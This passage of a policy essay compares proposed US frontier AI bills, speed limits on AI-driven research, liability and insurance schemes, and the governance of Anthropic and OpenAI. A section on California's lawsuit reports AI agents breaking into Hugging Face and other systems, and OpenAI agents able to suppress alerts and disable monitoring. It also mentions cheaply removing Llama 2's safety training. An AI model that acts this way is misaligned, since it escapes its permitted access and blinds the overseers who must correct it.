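No US federal law yet sets safety standards for frontier AI. The original FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte, Democrat Lori Trahan and others proposed in July 2026, would have required outside audits, incident reports and risk assessments, with the heaviest duties on the largest developers. It also aimed to set uniform national rules and avoid a patchwork of state laws (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). House committees approved 11 AI bills that summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Senate negotiators were also drafting a bill that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but would override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block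 unsafe models*, 2026).

By early December there were three main proposals, and none would override stronger state laws. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The table follows the comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Schiff (Democrat) | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) |
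| Who tests models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main requirement | Evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Government safety standards, before internal use as well as release |
| Limits on speed | None | None | The regulator could set them |
| Stage | Bill | Bill | Discussion draft |

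Of the three, the SAFE AI Act would change the incentives to race the most. Only it could limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow, and it would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. It also includes civil penalties and emergency powers to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Its main weakness is timing. Hashim and colleagues note that the emergency powers would start almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months. Developers would have time to train several more generations of models before then, and knowing the start date might encourage them to hurry.

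The Democrats' control of Congress from January 2027 improves the chances of all three, but President Trump could veto them. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, expects vetoes. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks that some Republicans have seen the harm of inaction and may cooperate. The White House has also moved somewhat toward oversight. Its "SI Force" has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

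Companies also try to write the rules. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is today. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that after similar criticism from other safety advocates, Anthropic said it would revise the draft. Even a company that sincerely wants regulation may prefer rules that place few burdens on it, so lawmakers have to judge its proposal by the text rather than by the company's motives.

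### Amodei's principles and a speed limit

Six weeks after the leak, Amodei published an outline for legislation with five principles. Stanton describes them in detail:

1. A developer assesses the risks whenever it starts training a frontier model or using one internally, and discloses serious incidents.
2. A government agency, or an organization it licenses, tests every frontier model. The government can block a release, and can also block training or internal use.
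3. Every frontier developer admits embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement.
5. The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

This goes well beyond what Amodei proposed in June, when he wanted the government to be able to block a model's deployment and warned against adopting stricter measures before the evidence supported them. By November he also wanted limits on what developers do before deployment. The change makes sense if AI does more of the research, because a developer can then gain a large lead from a model it never sells.

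Writing a speed limit into law is difficult. Amodei suggests one possibility, a waiting period during which a developer can't use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Suppose a developer takes 120 days to build each generation and must then wait 60 days before the new model can help with the next. Each generation takes up to 180 days, which is 50% longer. If AI later cuts the 120 days to ten, the same wait makes a generation take up to 70 days, or seven times as long. A fixed wait would therefore slow runaway progress far more than today's progress.

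A developer could avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps, so that none counts as much more capable than the one before. The law could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed its wait.

Another approach is to limit capability growth directly. The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, make companies set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". The regulator would presumably measure that growth with tests, so developers, who now look for the highest score they can report, would instead want their models to score low.

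The Act would also allow limits on research inputs such as computing power. Computing power is easier to measure than capability, but researchers keep finding ways to do more with the same chips. If the useful work from each chip tripled every year, a developer with a fixed allowance would have nine times as much effective computing power after two years.

CAISI could also require "meaningful human oversight" of AI research, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated research. The difficulty is deciding what counts as "meaningful", since a person who approves 1,000 changes a day is not really overseeing them. A waiting period seems the easiest of these limits to enforce, because an evaluator inside the company mainly has to check two dates.

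The usual objection to any speed limit is that China would catch up. Amodei proposes slowing China as well, through export controls and better protection against theft and copying, but this helps only if the controls work. If a speed limit cut American progress by a quarter and China kept its present pace, an average lead of seven months would disappear after about 28 months.

### Liability, taxes and insurance

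A government can let developers decide how careful to be and make them pay for harm, either through a tax on risky products before launch or through liability afterwards. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) explains why a tax is hard to set when regulators can't observe what developers believe about their own products.

Suppose two developers would each earn 10 from launching a product that might do 100 of harm. Each correctly estimates its own product's chance of doing that harm, which is 5% for one and 30% for the other. Only the safer product is worth launching, because its expected harm is 5, which is less than the 10 it would earn, while the other's is 30. But the regulator can't tell them apart, so it has to charge both developers the same tax. That tax will stop both launches if it is above 10 and neither if it is lower.

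Liability solves this problem by using what each developer knows. If each developer must pay for all the harm it causes, the safer one expects to pay 5 and launches, while the riskier one expects to pay 30 and doesn't. But liability doesn't help against overconfidence. A developer that believed its chance of harm was 5% when it was really 30% would launch anyway, and optimists are probably common among people who start AI companies.

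Bankruptcy sets another limit, because a company can't pay more than it has. If the more dangerous developer has assets of only 20, it expects to lose 30% of 20, or 6, so it launches to earn 10. A catastrophe could cost far more than even rich frontier developers own. The International Monetary Fund estimated that the coronavirus pandemic would cost the world economy about $12.5 trillion by 2024. Anthropic's $131 billion in cash would pay for about 1% of that.

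Guerreiro and his colleagues find that combining liability with mandatory testing comes close to the best outcome when tests are cheap, even if developers can go bankrupt. Testing can stop a dangerous product whose developer has too little to lose to be deterred by liability.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* calculates how much liability would stop a race between two competitors. Let V be the value of the AI to whoever launches it first, I the cost of launching, π the chance that the AI is safe, and D the loss each competitor suffers in a catastrophe. The leader's expected payoff is πV − (1 − π)D − I, and the follower's is −(1 − π)D. As described earlier, the expected loss from catastrophe is the same for both, so each competitor prefers to lead whenever πV is greater than I. The paper calls the range of cases in which they launch despite expecting a loss the "suicide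 region".

For example, let I = 10, π = 0.8 and D = 500. Each competitor will launch once V reaches 12.5, although a launch brings the leader a loss on average until V reaches 137.5, and the two together until it reaches 262.5. If the leader alone must pay P when its AI proves unsafe, the launch point rises to

(I + (1 − π)P) / π.

This equals 262.5 when P is 1,000, or 2D, which makes the leader pay for both competitors' losses as well as bearing its own. P would have to be higher to cover bystanders, whom the model leaves out.

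A court can't collect damages after the worst catastrophes, so the paper proposes that a developer pay a deposit before launch. The developer would lose the deposit if it launched without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a disaster followed. According to the paper, nobody could afford a deposit of 2D, but a smaller one would still help. In the example, a liability of 100 would raise the launch point from 12.5 to 37.5.

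The proposed deposit could be much smaller than 2D. The formula assumes that the leader pays only if its AI proves unsafe, which has a 20% chance here, but a developer that launched without a certificate would be certain to lose its deposit. A deposit of 200 would therefore be enough. But the certificate would have to be trustworthy, because a developer that obtained one could no longer lose its deposit.

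Compulsory insurance already exists for nuclear power. American reactor owners must each buy about $500 million of cover. If an accident costs more, all of them contribute, up to a total of roughly $16 billion, and the law caps their liability at that level. This pooling gives each company a reason to care about its competitors' safety. But if a pool charged AI developers the same amount whoever caused the accident, the cost would not affect the decision to launch, just as D does not. The pool would therefore have to charge riskier developers more.

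Insurers may not want to cover AI risks. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several, including AIG, had sought permission to exclude AI from some of their policies. Insurers use past claims to price ordinary accidents, but there are no past claims for an AI catastrophe.

From December 9, 2026, a new EU directive makes companies liable for injuries and property damage caused by defective software, including AI, without proof of negligence. This should make developers more careful about common faults, but it does little to prevent rare disasters whose damages no company could pay.

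### Sharing the prize

If the loser of a race also gets something, winning matters less. In the two-firm example, suppose the winner must give the loser a share of the prize. A 32% share is enough to keep both firms careful if each expects the other to be. At 46%, each firm does better by being careful even against a fast rival. The paper on the suicide region gives a similar figure. With the numbers used above, the follower would need about 48% of the market to delay a launch until it benefits both competitors. So the prize has to be split almost evenly, and leading companies usually offer their rivals much less than that.

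Under a windfall clause, developers promise to give away much of any enormous profit for the public's benefit. Bova and colleagues show that its effect depends on how much the companies value the causes that receive the money. In the earlier example, the risk of disaster fell from 67% to 42% when two rivals pledged half the profit to causes they valued as highly as their own earnings. The risk would be 52% if they valued those causes only half as much, and would stay at 67% if they didn't value them at all.

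Companies can still gain by signing. In the middle case, each company's expected payoff rises from 0.17 to 0.24 of the full prize, because the lower risk of disaster is worth more to it than the money it gives up. But each would prefer that only its rival sign, so Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause take effect only when every competitor has signed.

The main objection is that the winner might break its promise, and the closest real example supports this objection. In 2019 OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with any further profit going to its nonprofit parent. OpenAI dropped the cap in October 2025, before any investor had come near it, and gave the nonprofit a stake of about 26% in the company. A tax on extreme profits would be harder to escape, though a government could repeal it or spend the money on things developers don't value.

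A leader may also license its technology to a potential rival so that the rival has less reason to develop something better, as the economist Nancy Gallini showed in 1984. Suppose a newcomer could spend 30 on a 50% chance of winning a prize of 100, for an expected gain of 20. If the leader offers a licence worth 25, the newcomer does better by accepting it, and the leader keeps 75 instead of the 50 it could expect from a race.

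The safety benefit is that one fewer company would hurry to build a frontier model. But the leader would have to keep making such offers, and the licences would spread a powerful technology to more companies. The offer could also look like a payment to stay out of the market. In 2013 the US Supreme Court ruled that drug companies can break competition law by paying makers of generic drugs to delay a competing product.

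### Fewer competitors, or a public one

In some of the models described earlier, a race is safer with fewer developers, which is a reason for developers to merge. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. But each company decides for itself whether a rival is safety-conscious, and OpenAI and Anthropic have not joined forces even though each says that safety is central to its work. According to press reports, OpenAI's board approached Amodei about a merger after dismissing Altman in November 2023, but he declined.

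Several researchers have proposed a joint international laboratory, often modeled on CERN, Europe's particle physics laboratory. Governments would do the most dangerous research there together and stop private companies from doing it elsewhere. The Baruch Plan of 1946 is a closer comparison than CERN, because nobody expected to earn money or win wars with CERN's discoveries. Under the plan, the United States proposed an international authority to control atomic energy and offered to give up its bombs once the controls were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the plan failed. A leading AI company or country would also have to decide what to give up and when.

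Having fewer competitors would also give those that remain more power. Competition let the Defense Department replace Anthropic within hours, but it also prevents any one company from dictating terms to a government. Customers would lose the ability to switch to another company, and outsiders could no longer rely on a rival with the skill and motive to check a laboratory's results.

Judging by the Delphi survey described earlier, experts expect policy to reduce the dangers of racing more than those of concentrated power. A merger would therefore reduce the more manageable danger, racing, while increasing the danger of concentrated power. Supporters of a joint laboratory can reply that several governments would supervise it and that independent evaluators would work inside it. These safeguards would help, but they would be tried for the first time on the most powerful AI in the world.

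A public developer avoids some of this danger if it works alongside private ones. In September 2025, Swiss public institutions released an open model, Apertus, with details of its training data and methods. Researchers can study it and customers can use it as an alternative, but it is far from the frontier, so it does nothing to slow the leaders. Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues suggest that a public developer at the frontier might make private ones more cautious. It could equally join the race, especially if politicians judged it by whether their country was ahead.

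### Races for credit and trust

Scientists would rush less if they lost less credit by coming second. In the earlier example, if they lost a tenth of the credit instead of half, another month of checks would be worthwhile at up to a 48% chance of being beaten, instead of 9.5%. Journals can reduce the loss. Since 2018, *PLOS Biology* has been willing to consider a paper even if a rival published the same finding up to six months earlier. This probably matters little to AI companies, which want headlines more than journal articles, but it could help the academics who compete with them.

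Registration could make benchmark scores more trustworthy. Before testing a model, a developer would announce which model it was going to test and how, and it would then publish the result whatever it was. Medical trials already use registration. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) studied large US government-funded trials of treatments for heart disease. Before 2000, 17 of 30 found a significant benefit. Afterwards, when researchers had to register their trials and state their main outcome in advance, only two of 25 did. Other practices may have changed too, but the drop is large enough to suggest that researchers had been choosing their best results.

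A developer could test 27 variants in private and register only the winner. Registration would therefore work best when an outside organization runs the test and keeps the questions secret, because that organization could record every attempt.

Incident reporting helps regulators learn about failures that developers would rather hide. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Companies might still avoid reporting an incident by describing it as too minor. Aviation has reduced this problem by protecting people who report. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of mistakes from pilots and others, and the aviation regulator usually doesn't punish people who promptly report an unintentional violation. Confidentiality also keeps rivals from learning about the incident.

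Employees can reveal what their company doesn't report. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticize it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists exposed it. SB 53 now protects AI employees who report catastrophic dangers, but mainly those whose job is to manage such risks, so an engineer who notices a skipped test may have less protection. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) also calls for outside monitors and argues that only a law can require them at every company.

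To govern the race for users' trust, regulators need evidence about how chatbots behave over months of use, which only the companies have. The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from online platforms with more than 45 million European users, and requires yearly outside audits of them. Lawmakers could extend both rules to widely used chatbots. An auditor could then check whether a developer had chosen a version because people used it more, even though it corrected their mistakes less often.

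Agreeable answers are sometimes good ones, so an auditor can't just count how often a chatbot agrees. Because conversations are private, researchers would also need users' consent or data that can't identify them. Auditors could avoid both problems by using test questions with known answers, which would show whether a chatbot tells people what they want to hear when it is false. Personal advice, where flattery may do the most harm, would remain harder to check.

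### How the policies compare

| Policy | Race it affects | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum standards and mandatory tests | Commercial | Formal models; EU enforcement began only in August 2026 | Rules can fall behind the technology |
| Speed limit on AI-driven research | Commercial and national | Simple calculations; Anthropic's own wait is too recent to judge | Capability is hard to measure, and foreign rivals may not slow down |
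| Liability, deposits and insurance | Commercial | Economic models; the nuclear industry's shared cover | No company could pay for a catastrophe |
| Windfall clause or tax on extreme profits | Commercial | The model by Bova and colleagues; OpenAI's abandoned profit cap | The winner may break its promise |
| Sharing technology to deter entry | Commercial | Gallini's model of licensing | It spreads powerful technology and may break competition law |
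| Mergers or a joint laboratory | Commercial and national | Models disagree on details; the Baruch Plan failed | Concentrated power |
| Public developer | Commercial and national | One model; Apertus is far from the frontier | It may become another racer |
| Credit for coming second | Epistemic (discovery) | Hill and Stein's work on fear of rivals | AI companies want publicity more than journal articles |
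| Registering evaluations | Epistemic (credit) | Medical trials before and after registration | Developers can run private tests first |
| Incident reports and whistleblower protection | Commercial and epistemic (judging rivals) | Confidential reporting in aviation | Companies under-report, and the law protects only some staff |
| Researcher access and engagement audits | Epistemic (trust) | EU rules for online platforms, too new to judge | Flattery is hard to measure in personal advice |

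## Is a race harder to govern when the racers are private companies?

Private companies are easier to govern than states, because a government can inspect, fine or close a company on its own territory without negotiating a treaty. But the officials who would do this usually know less about AI than the developers, need the developers' products, and answer to politicians whom the companies lobby. They also have little authority over developers abroad. So whether a race among companies is harder to govern depends mostly on whether governments use the power they have.

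### The power governments already have

Governments have much more power over companies than over each other. In June 2026 the US government effectively took two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market by placing them under export controls. It let them return after working with the company to strengthen their security, according to *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). By contrast, other governments did not stop North Korea from withdrawing from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and testing a nuclear bomb three years later.

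Governments can also sue the people who run the companies. When Florida sued OpenAI in June, its attorney general's office asked the court to hold Sam Altman personally liable. The state is seeking penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). In a race between states, the leaders face nothing similar because a serving head of government usually has immunity in foreign courts.

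Companies that sell shares also have to publish a great deal. The public knows how much Anthropic has promised to spend on computing power because US law requires such disclosures and punishes false ones. The Soviet Union, by contrast, kept its biological weapons programme secret.

China's government has just as much power over its own companies. In November 2020 it stopped the share sale of Ant Group, a payments company, two days before trading was due to begin. Five months later it fined Ant's affiliate Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion). If Washington and Beijing agreed on a limit for AI, each could probably impose it at home. Reaching that agreement is the difficult part, and it would be just as difficult if the developers were state laboratories.

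### Rules that only some companies have seen

Forlini reports that several large developers and some smaller companies travelled to Washington on August 4, 2026, to review a draft of the government's framework for testing frontier models, which the White House did not plan to publish.

Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, describes leaked details of the framework. It reportedly covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national security risk, but a person familiar with the meeting told Nolan that neither term was clearly defined. Officials may classify the tests that determine which models are covered. The head of the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency, makes the final decision.

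Only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework, according to Nolan's source. Smaller and open-source developers worry that such rules could strengthen the companies that are already ahead. The framework appears to omit open-weight models. Some of these developers think the omission helps companies trying to catch up, because they would face fewer obstacles, while others fear that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved".

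One worry is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. The economist George Stigler gave the standard explanation in 1971. A rule may be worth billions to a few companies and only a few dollars to each member of the public, so the companies work much harder to influence it. They also employ the experts the regulator needs to consult.

What we know of the framework only partly fits that explanation. The rules would reportedly limit a developer's access to its own model during the 30-day review. That could take away up to a month of research with its best model, which a captured regulator would be unlikely to require. But participation is voluntary, and the companies that were present learned what the government wants to see, while small developers that haven't read the rules can't prepare for them.

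The government has good reason to keep its test questions secret, as some benchmark testers do, but that reason doesn't apply to the definition of a covered model or to what happens when a model fails. Unless those are published, outsiders can't tell whether the largest companies received favourable terms. Critics with opposite views of regulation have objected. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, argues that a rulebook known only to technology companies doesn't work. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, calls the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime".

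### What regulators can't see

A regulator usually learns about a developer's mistakes from the developer. On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face and similar incidents. According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the state claims that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The state says its subpoenas produced "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages.

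OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the organizations affected. It also objected that California had singled it out for a problem that every major developer has found. That objection has some merit, since Anthropic has confirmed three break-ins by its own models and Meta has disclosed one. But California's complaint is partly about what OpenAI told investigators, and other companies' incidents have no bearing on that. A court has not yet ruled on the dispute.

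Even a developer may not know everything its agents have done. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pointed to OpenAI's own October report that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. An investigator would then be relying on company logs that the agents could have affected.

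California wants $2,500 for each violation. If the court counted only 80 incidents, the total would be $200,000, which OpenAI earned about every four minutes in the second quarter. But California courts can count each deceptive message separately, and on that basis they ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $302 million in a case about surgical mesh. California also wants OpenAI to surrender the profits from its allegedly risky practices and change how it works. A court order requiring this could matter more than the fine.

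The FTC is trying to close the same gap in knowledge. It subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in October as part of an investigation it began in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that each company received 50 pages of demands for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. On October 26, the day Anthropic published its plan to sell shares, the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives.

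*FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI promised to "engage constructively". Anthropic warned investors that the FTC's investigation could bring significant costs and force the company to change the design of its models, so the FTC may influence a developer's products before proving any wrongdoing.

Still, the FTC's powers are slow and poorly suited to AI safety. It can act against unfair or deceptive practices, so it can more easily pursue a developer that lies about its safeguards than one that honestly describes a dangerous model. It also usually can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind, and must instead obtain an order and then catch the company breaking it. Facebook accepted such an order over privacy in 2012 and in 2019 paid $5 billion for violating it, a seven-year gap in which an AI developer could release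 dozens of models.

A government can also use these powers selectively. Anthropic told investors to expect a disproportionate share of official scrutiny, and Curi thinks the FTC's demand appears to confirm this. The evidence is weak, because the FTC says individuals at other AI companies received similar demands. But a developer that expects punishment for political reasons may share less with regulators, which would widen the gap between what it knows and what they know.

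Governments also depend on these companies. The Pentagon could punish Anthropic in early 2026 partly because OpenAI was ready to replace it. Punishing all three leading developers at once would have been much harder.

### Campaign money

AI companies and their investors funded both sides of a campaign over regulation in the November 2026 congressional elections. They mostly used super PACs, political funds that can spend unlimited amounts on an election if they don't coordinate with the candidates. Leading the Future, whose largest donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, favors light national rules that override state laws. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, favors stronger safeguards.

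AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic alone earned that much about every ten hours in the third quarter. Nearly a third of the money went to one Democratic primary in New York. On the industry's side, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who helped write the state's AI safety law. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

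In the general election, two funds linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent nicknamed her "Data Center Darline" and won. On the same night, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

These results are evidence against the idea that AI companies can simply buy elections, but weaker evidence against capture. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that by late October only 5% of the super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent most of its general election money on safe seats, where money can't change who wins but may earn the goodwill of someone certain to be in Congress. Voters also had little chance to punish anyone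 for the August framework, because few had heard of it and nobody outside a small group could read it.

Part of the AI industry funds advocacy for stronger regulation, though the industry is usually seen as resisting it. Sledge reports that Dario Amodei gave $1 million to Public First, and that Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit on condition that none of it go to elections. If these groups succeed, the public could get stronger rules, but Anthropic could also have more influence over the details than its competitors.

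### Models that nobody can recall

The June restrictions worked because Anthropic runs its models on computers that it controls. The developer of an open-weight model doesn't control the copies that other people run. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and DeepSeek's app disappeared from Italian app stores, but Italians could still download the company's R1 model and run it themselves.

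Users can also remove a downloaded model's safeguards. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues undid most of the safety training in a large version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. A developer can correct a dangerous fault in a closed model for every user at once, but with an open-weight model it can only publish a new version and hope that people stop using the old one.

The August framework apparently leaves out open-weight models, including those from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which Nolan says Washington worries about most. Including them would have done little, because Chinese companies have no obligation to submit their models to an American agency. American rules on closed models therefore delay the spread of dangerous abilities but don't permanently prevent it. When the best open-weight models trailed closed ones by about four months, a dangerous ability the government kept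 off the market might have been freely available four months later.

Four months can be useful if defenders spend them repairing software. A government also keeps some control after a model is released, since the largest open-weight models need expensive chips, which most people rent from cloud companies that governments can regulate. But a decision about an open-weight model should be made before its release, and only China's government can require that for a Chinese model.

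### What the owners can demand

Company directors have a looser legal duty to investors than many people think. If the law obliged directors to put profit first, investors could make a developer harder to govern. Directors of an ordinary company in Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, have to act carefully and loyally in the interests of the company and its shareholders, but courts rarely overrule an informed decision by directors with no personal interest in the outcome. A board can therefore delay a dangerous model if it believes a disaster would hurt the company more than the delay.

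Shareholders can sue a board for neglecting safety. In 2021, insurers for Boeing's directors agreed to pay $237.5 million to settle a suit alleging that the board had failed to oversee aircraft safety.

The difficulty comes when safety would cost shareholders money they will never get back. The controlling owners of Craigslist, the classified advertising site, adopted a defence against eBay, a minority shareholder, because they wanted to preserve the site's public-service culture after their deaths. In 2010 a Delaware court ruled against them, holding that directors of a for-profit company can't openly pursue a policy that gives up shareholder value for the benefit of others.

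The directors of a public benefit corporation must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company materially affects, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and it gives its purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Its directors could lawfully accept a permanent loss to prevent a catastrophe. They could also decide that humanity is better off if Anthropic stays ahead, and a court would probably accept that decision. Only shareholders can sue over how the directors balance these interests, so the people at risk can't use this duty to make the company more careful.

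Investors may still make caution expensive. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some would value Anthropic's shares less because of its legal form. If that lowered the company's expected value of $1.5 trillion by 10%, Anthropic would have to sell 3.7% of itself instead of 3.3% to raise $50 billion. The company could bear that, but a much larger discount could hurt it because it needs so much computing power.

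Ownership also gives the founders a financial incentive. In *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that each of the seven owns about 240 million shares, worth roughly $21 billion at the expected valuation. Each has pledged to give away 80%, which would leave them about $4 billion apiece. Their special voting share protects them from other investors, but they still have reason to care about the share price. The voting share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three founders in the company that holds it.

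### What the trust and the foundation can block

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses most of Anthropic's directors, can't directly order the company to stop a launch. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the company's filing expressly denies the trust any authority over daily management or strategy. The trustees would have to persuade or replace the directors, who would then have to instruct the managers. That could work in a long dispute about policy, but it might be too slow to stop a launch planned for next week.

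The trust may have other powers. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reports that it can block important decisions, but that its terms are secret. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) mentions a much weaker power, the right to advance notice of certain major decisions.

A single vacancy can remove the trust's majority on Anthropic's board. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, counted seven board seats in early October, four of them for the trust to fill. One of those four was vacant, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three others, and the chief executive could break a tie. The trust could restore its majority by filling the seat. Mowshowitz also concludes that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together.

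OpenAI's foundation has more power on paper. Under the October 2025 restructuring, which the attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated with the company, the foundation appoints all the company's directors and can remove them. Its safety committee can order the company to halt a release. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profit.

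| | Anthropic's trust | OpenAI's foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Directors it can choose | A majority | All |
| Stake in the company's profits | None | About 26% of the shares in October 2025 |
| Power to stop a release | Through the directors; any veto is secret | Its safety committee can order a halt |
| Main weakness | Founders and employees can overrule it together | Its board and the company's have nearly the same members |

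OpenAI's two boards overlap, so much the same people supervise the company and run it. The foundation also gets richer when the company does. According to Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026), a coalition of more than 50 organizations asked California in May 2026 to reopen the deal, arguing that it doesn't adequately protect the nonprofit's mission. In its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, Public Citizen argues that OpenAI has functioned as a for-profit company since at least November 2023, whatever the nonprofit formally controls.

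In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman, the company's chief executive. The board had the legal right to do so, but more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and most of the board left. A body with the legal power to stop a company may fail to do so if the staff can continue the work elsewhere. A government order that covered every developer would be harder to escape, because the staff would face the same limit at their next employer.

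### Can a treaty reach a private company?

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, shows that a treaty signed by states can reach private companies. It obliges each member state to pass criminal laws that bind everyone on its territory, and its own citizens abroad. Companies must report through their governments what they make, and inspectors from an international organization in The Hague visit their plants. This example is relevant to AI because some people doubt that an agreement between states could control models built by companies.

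The rules depend on the chemical and the amount. Manufacturers use phosgene to make plastics, but armies used it to kill tens of thousands of soldiers in the First World War. A government must declare any plant that makes more than 30 tonnes of it a year, and inspectors can visit plants that make more than 200 tonnes. Inspectors carried out about 240 industrial inspections in a typical year before the pandemic. The treaty lets companies protect trade secrets, for example by covering equipment unrelated to the inspection.

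The American chemical industry supported the Chemical Weapons Convention, partly because the treaty bars members from trading certain chemicals with non-members. American companies would have lost sales if the United States had stayed out. An AI treaty could similarly deny advanced chips to developers in countries that refused to join. This would work best against countries that can't make such chips, and less well against China as its chip industry improves.

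The treaty has also failed in important ways, and the obstacle was governments, not private companies. Syria joined in 2013 and then used chemical weapons again. Members can demand a surprise inspection anywhere in another member's territory, but none had done so by 2025. American law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds.

### Supervisors who stay

Bank supervision, which Amodei uses as a model for embedded evaluators, is a closer precedent for daily oversight. US regulators keep examiners at the largest banks all year. The examiners have access to internal records, and the regulators can remove executives or restrict what a bank does.

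Regulators have limited a private company's growth before. In 2018, after Wells Fargo employees had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond about $1.95 trillion in assets until it improved its controls. The limit lasted until June 2025. Wells Fargo continued to serve its customers while its competitors grew. A similar limit on one careless AI developer would be a strong penalty, but it would slow the whole race only if the other developers faced limits too.

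Having examiners on site doesn't guarantee that anyone will act. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors. The Federal Reserve's own review found that the supervisors hadn't understood how serious the problems were and had then moved too slowly. An evaluator at an AI company would need the expertise to recognize a danger and a regulator willing to stop a profitable company because of it.

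### What carries over to AI

Frontier developers are easier to find than chemical plants. There are only a few of them, and they train their models in data centres that use as much electricity as a city. Inspectors can also count the chips. Training a model at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations would take 10,000 chips about 29 days, if each did 400 trillion useful operations a second. A company can't easily hide a project of that size, and the largest models now need much more computation.

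| | Chemical plants | Large banks | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | Thousands | Dozens of banks | A few companies and their data centres |
| What inspectors can count | Tonnes of each chemical | Loans, deposits and capital | Chips, electricity and arithmetic operations |
| What happens if something leaves | The plant's stock shrinks | The accounts change | A copy leaves and the original stays |
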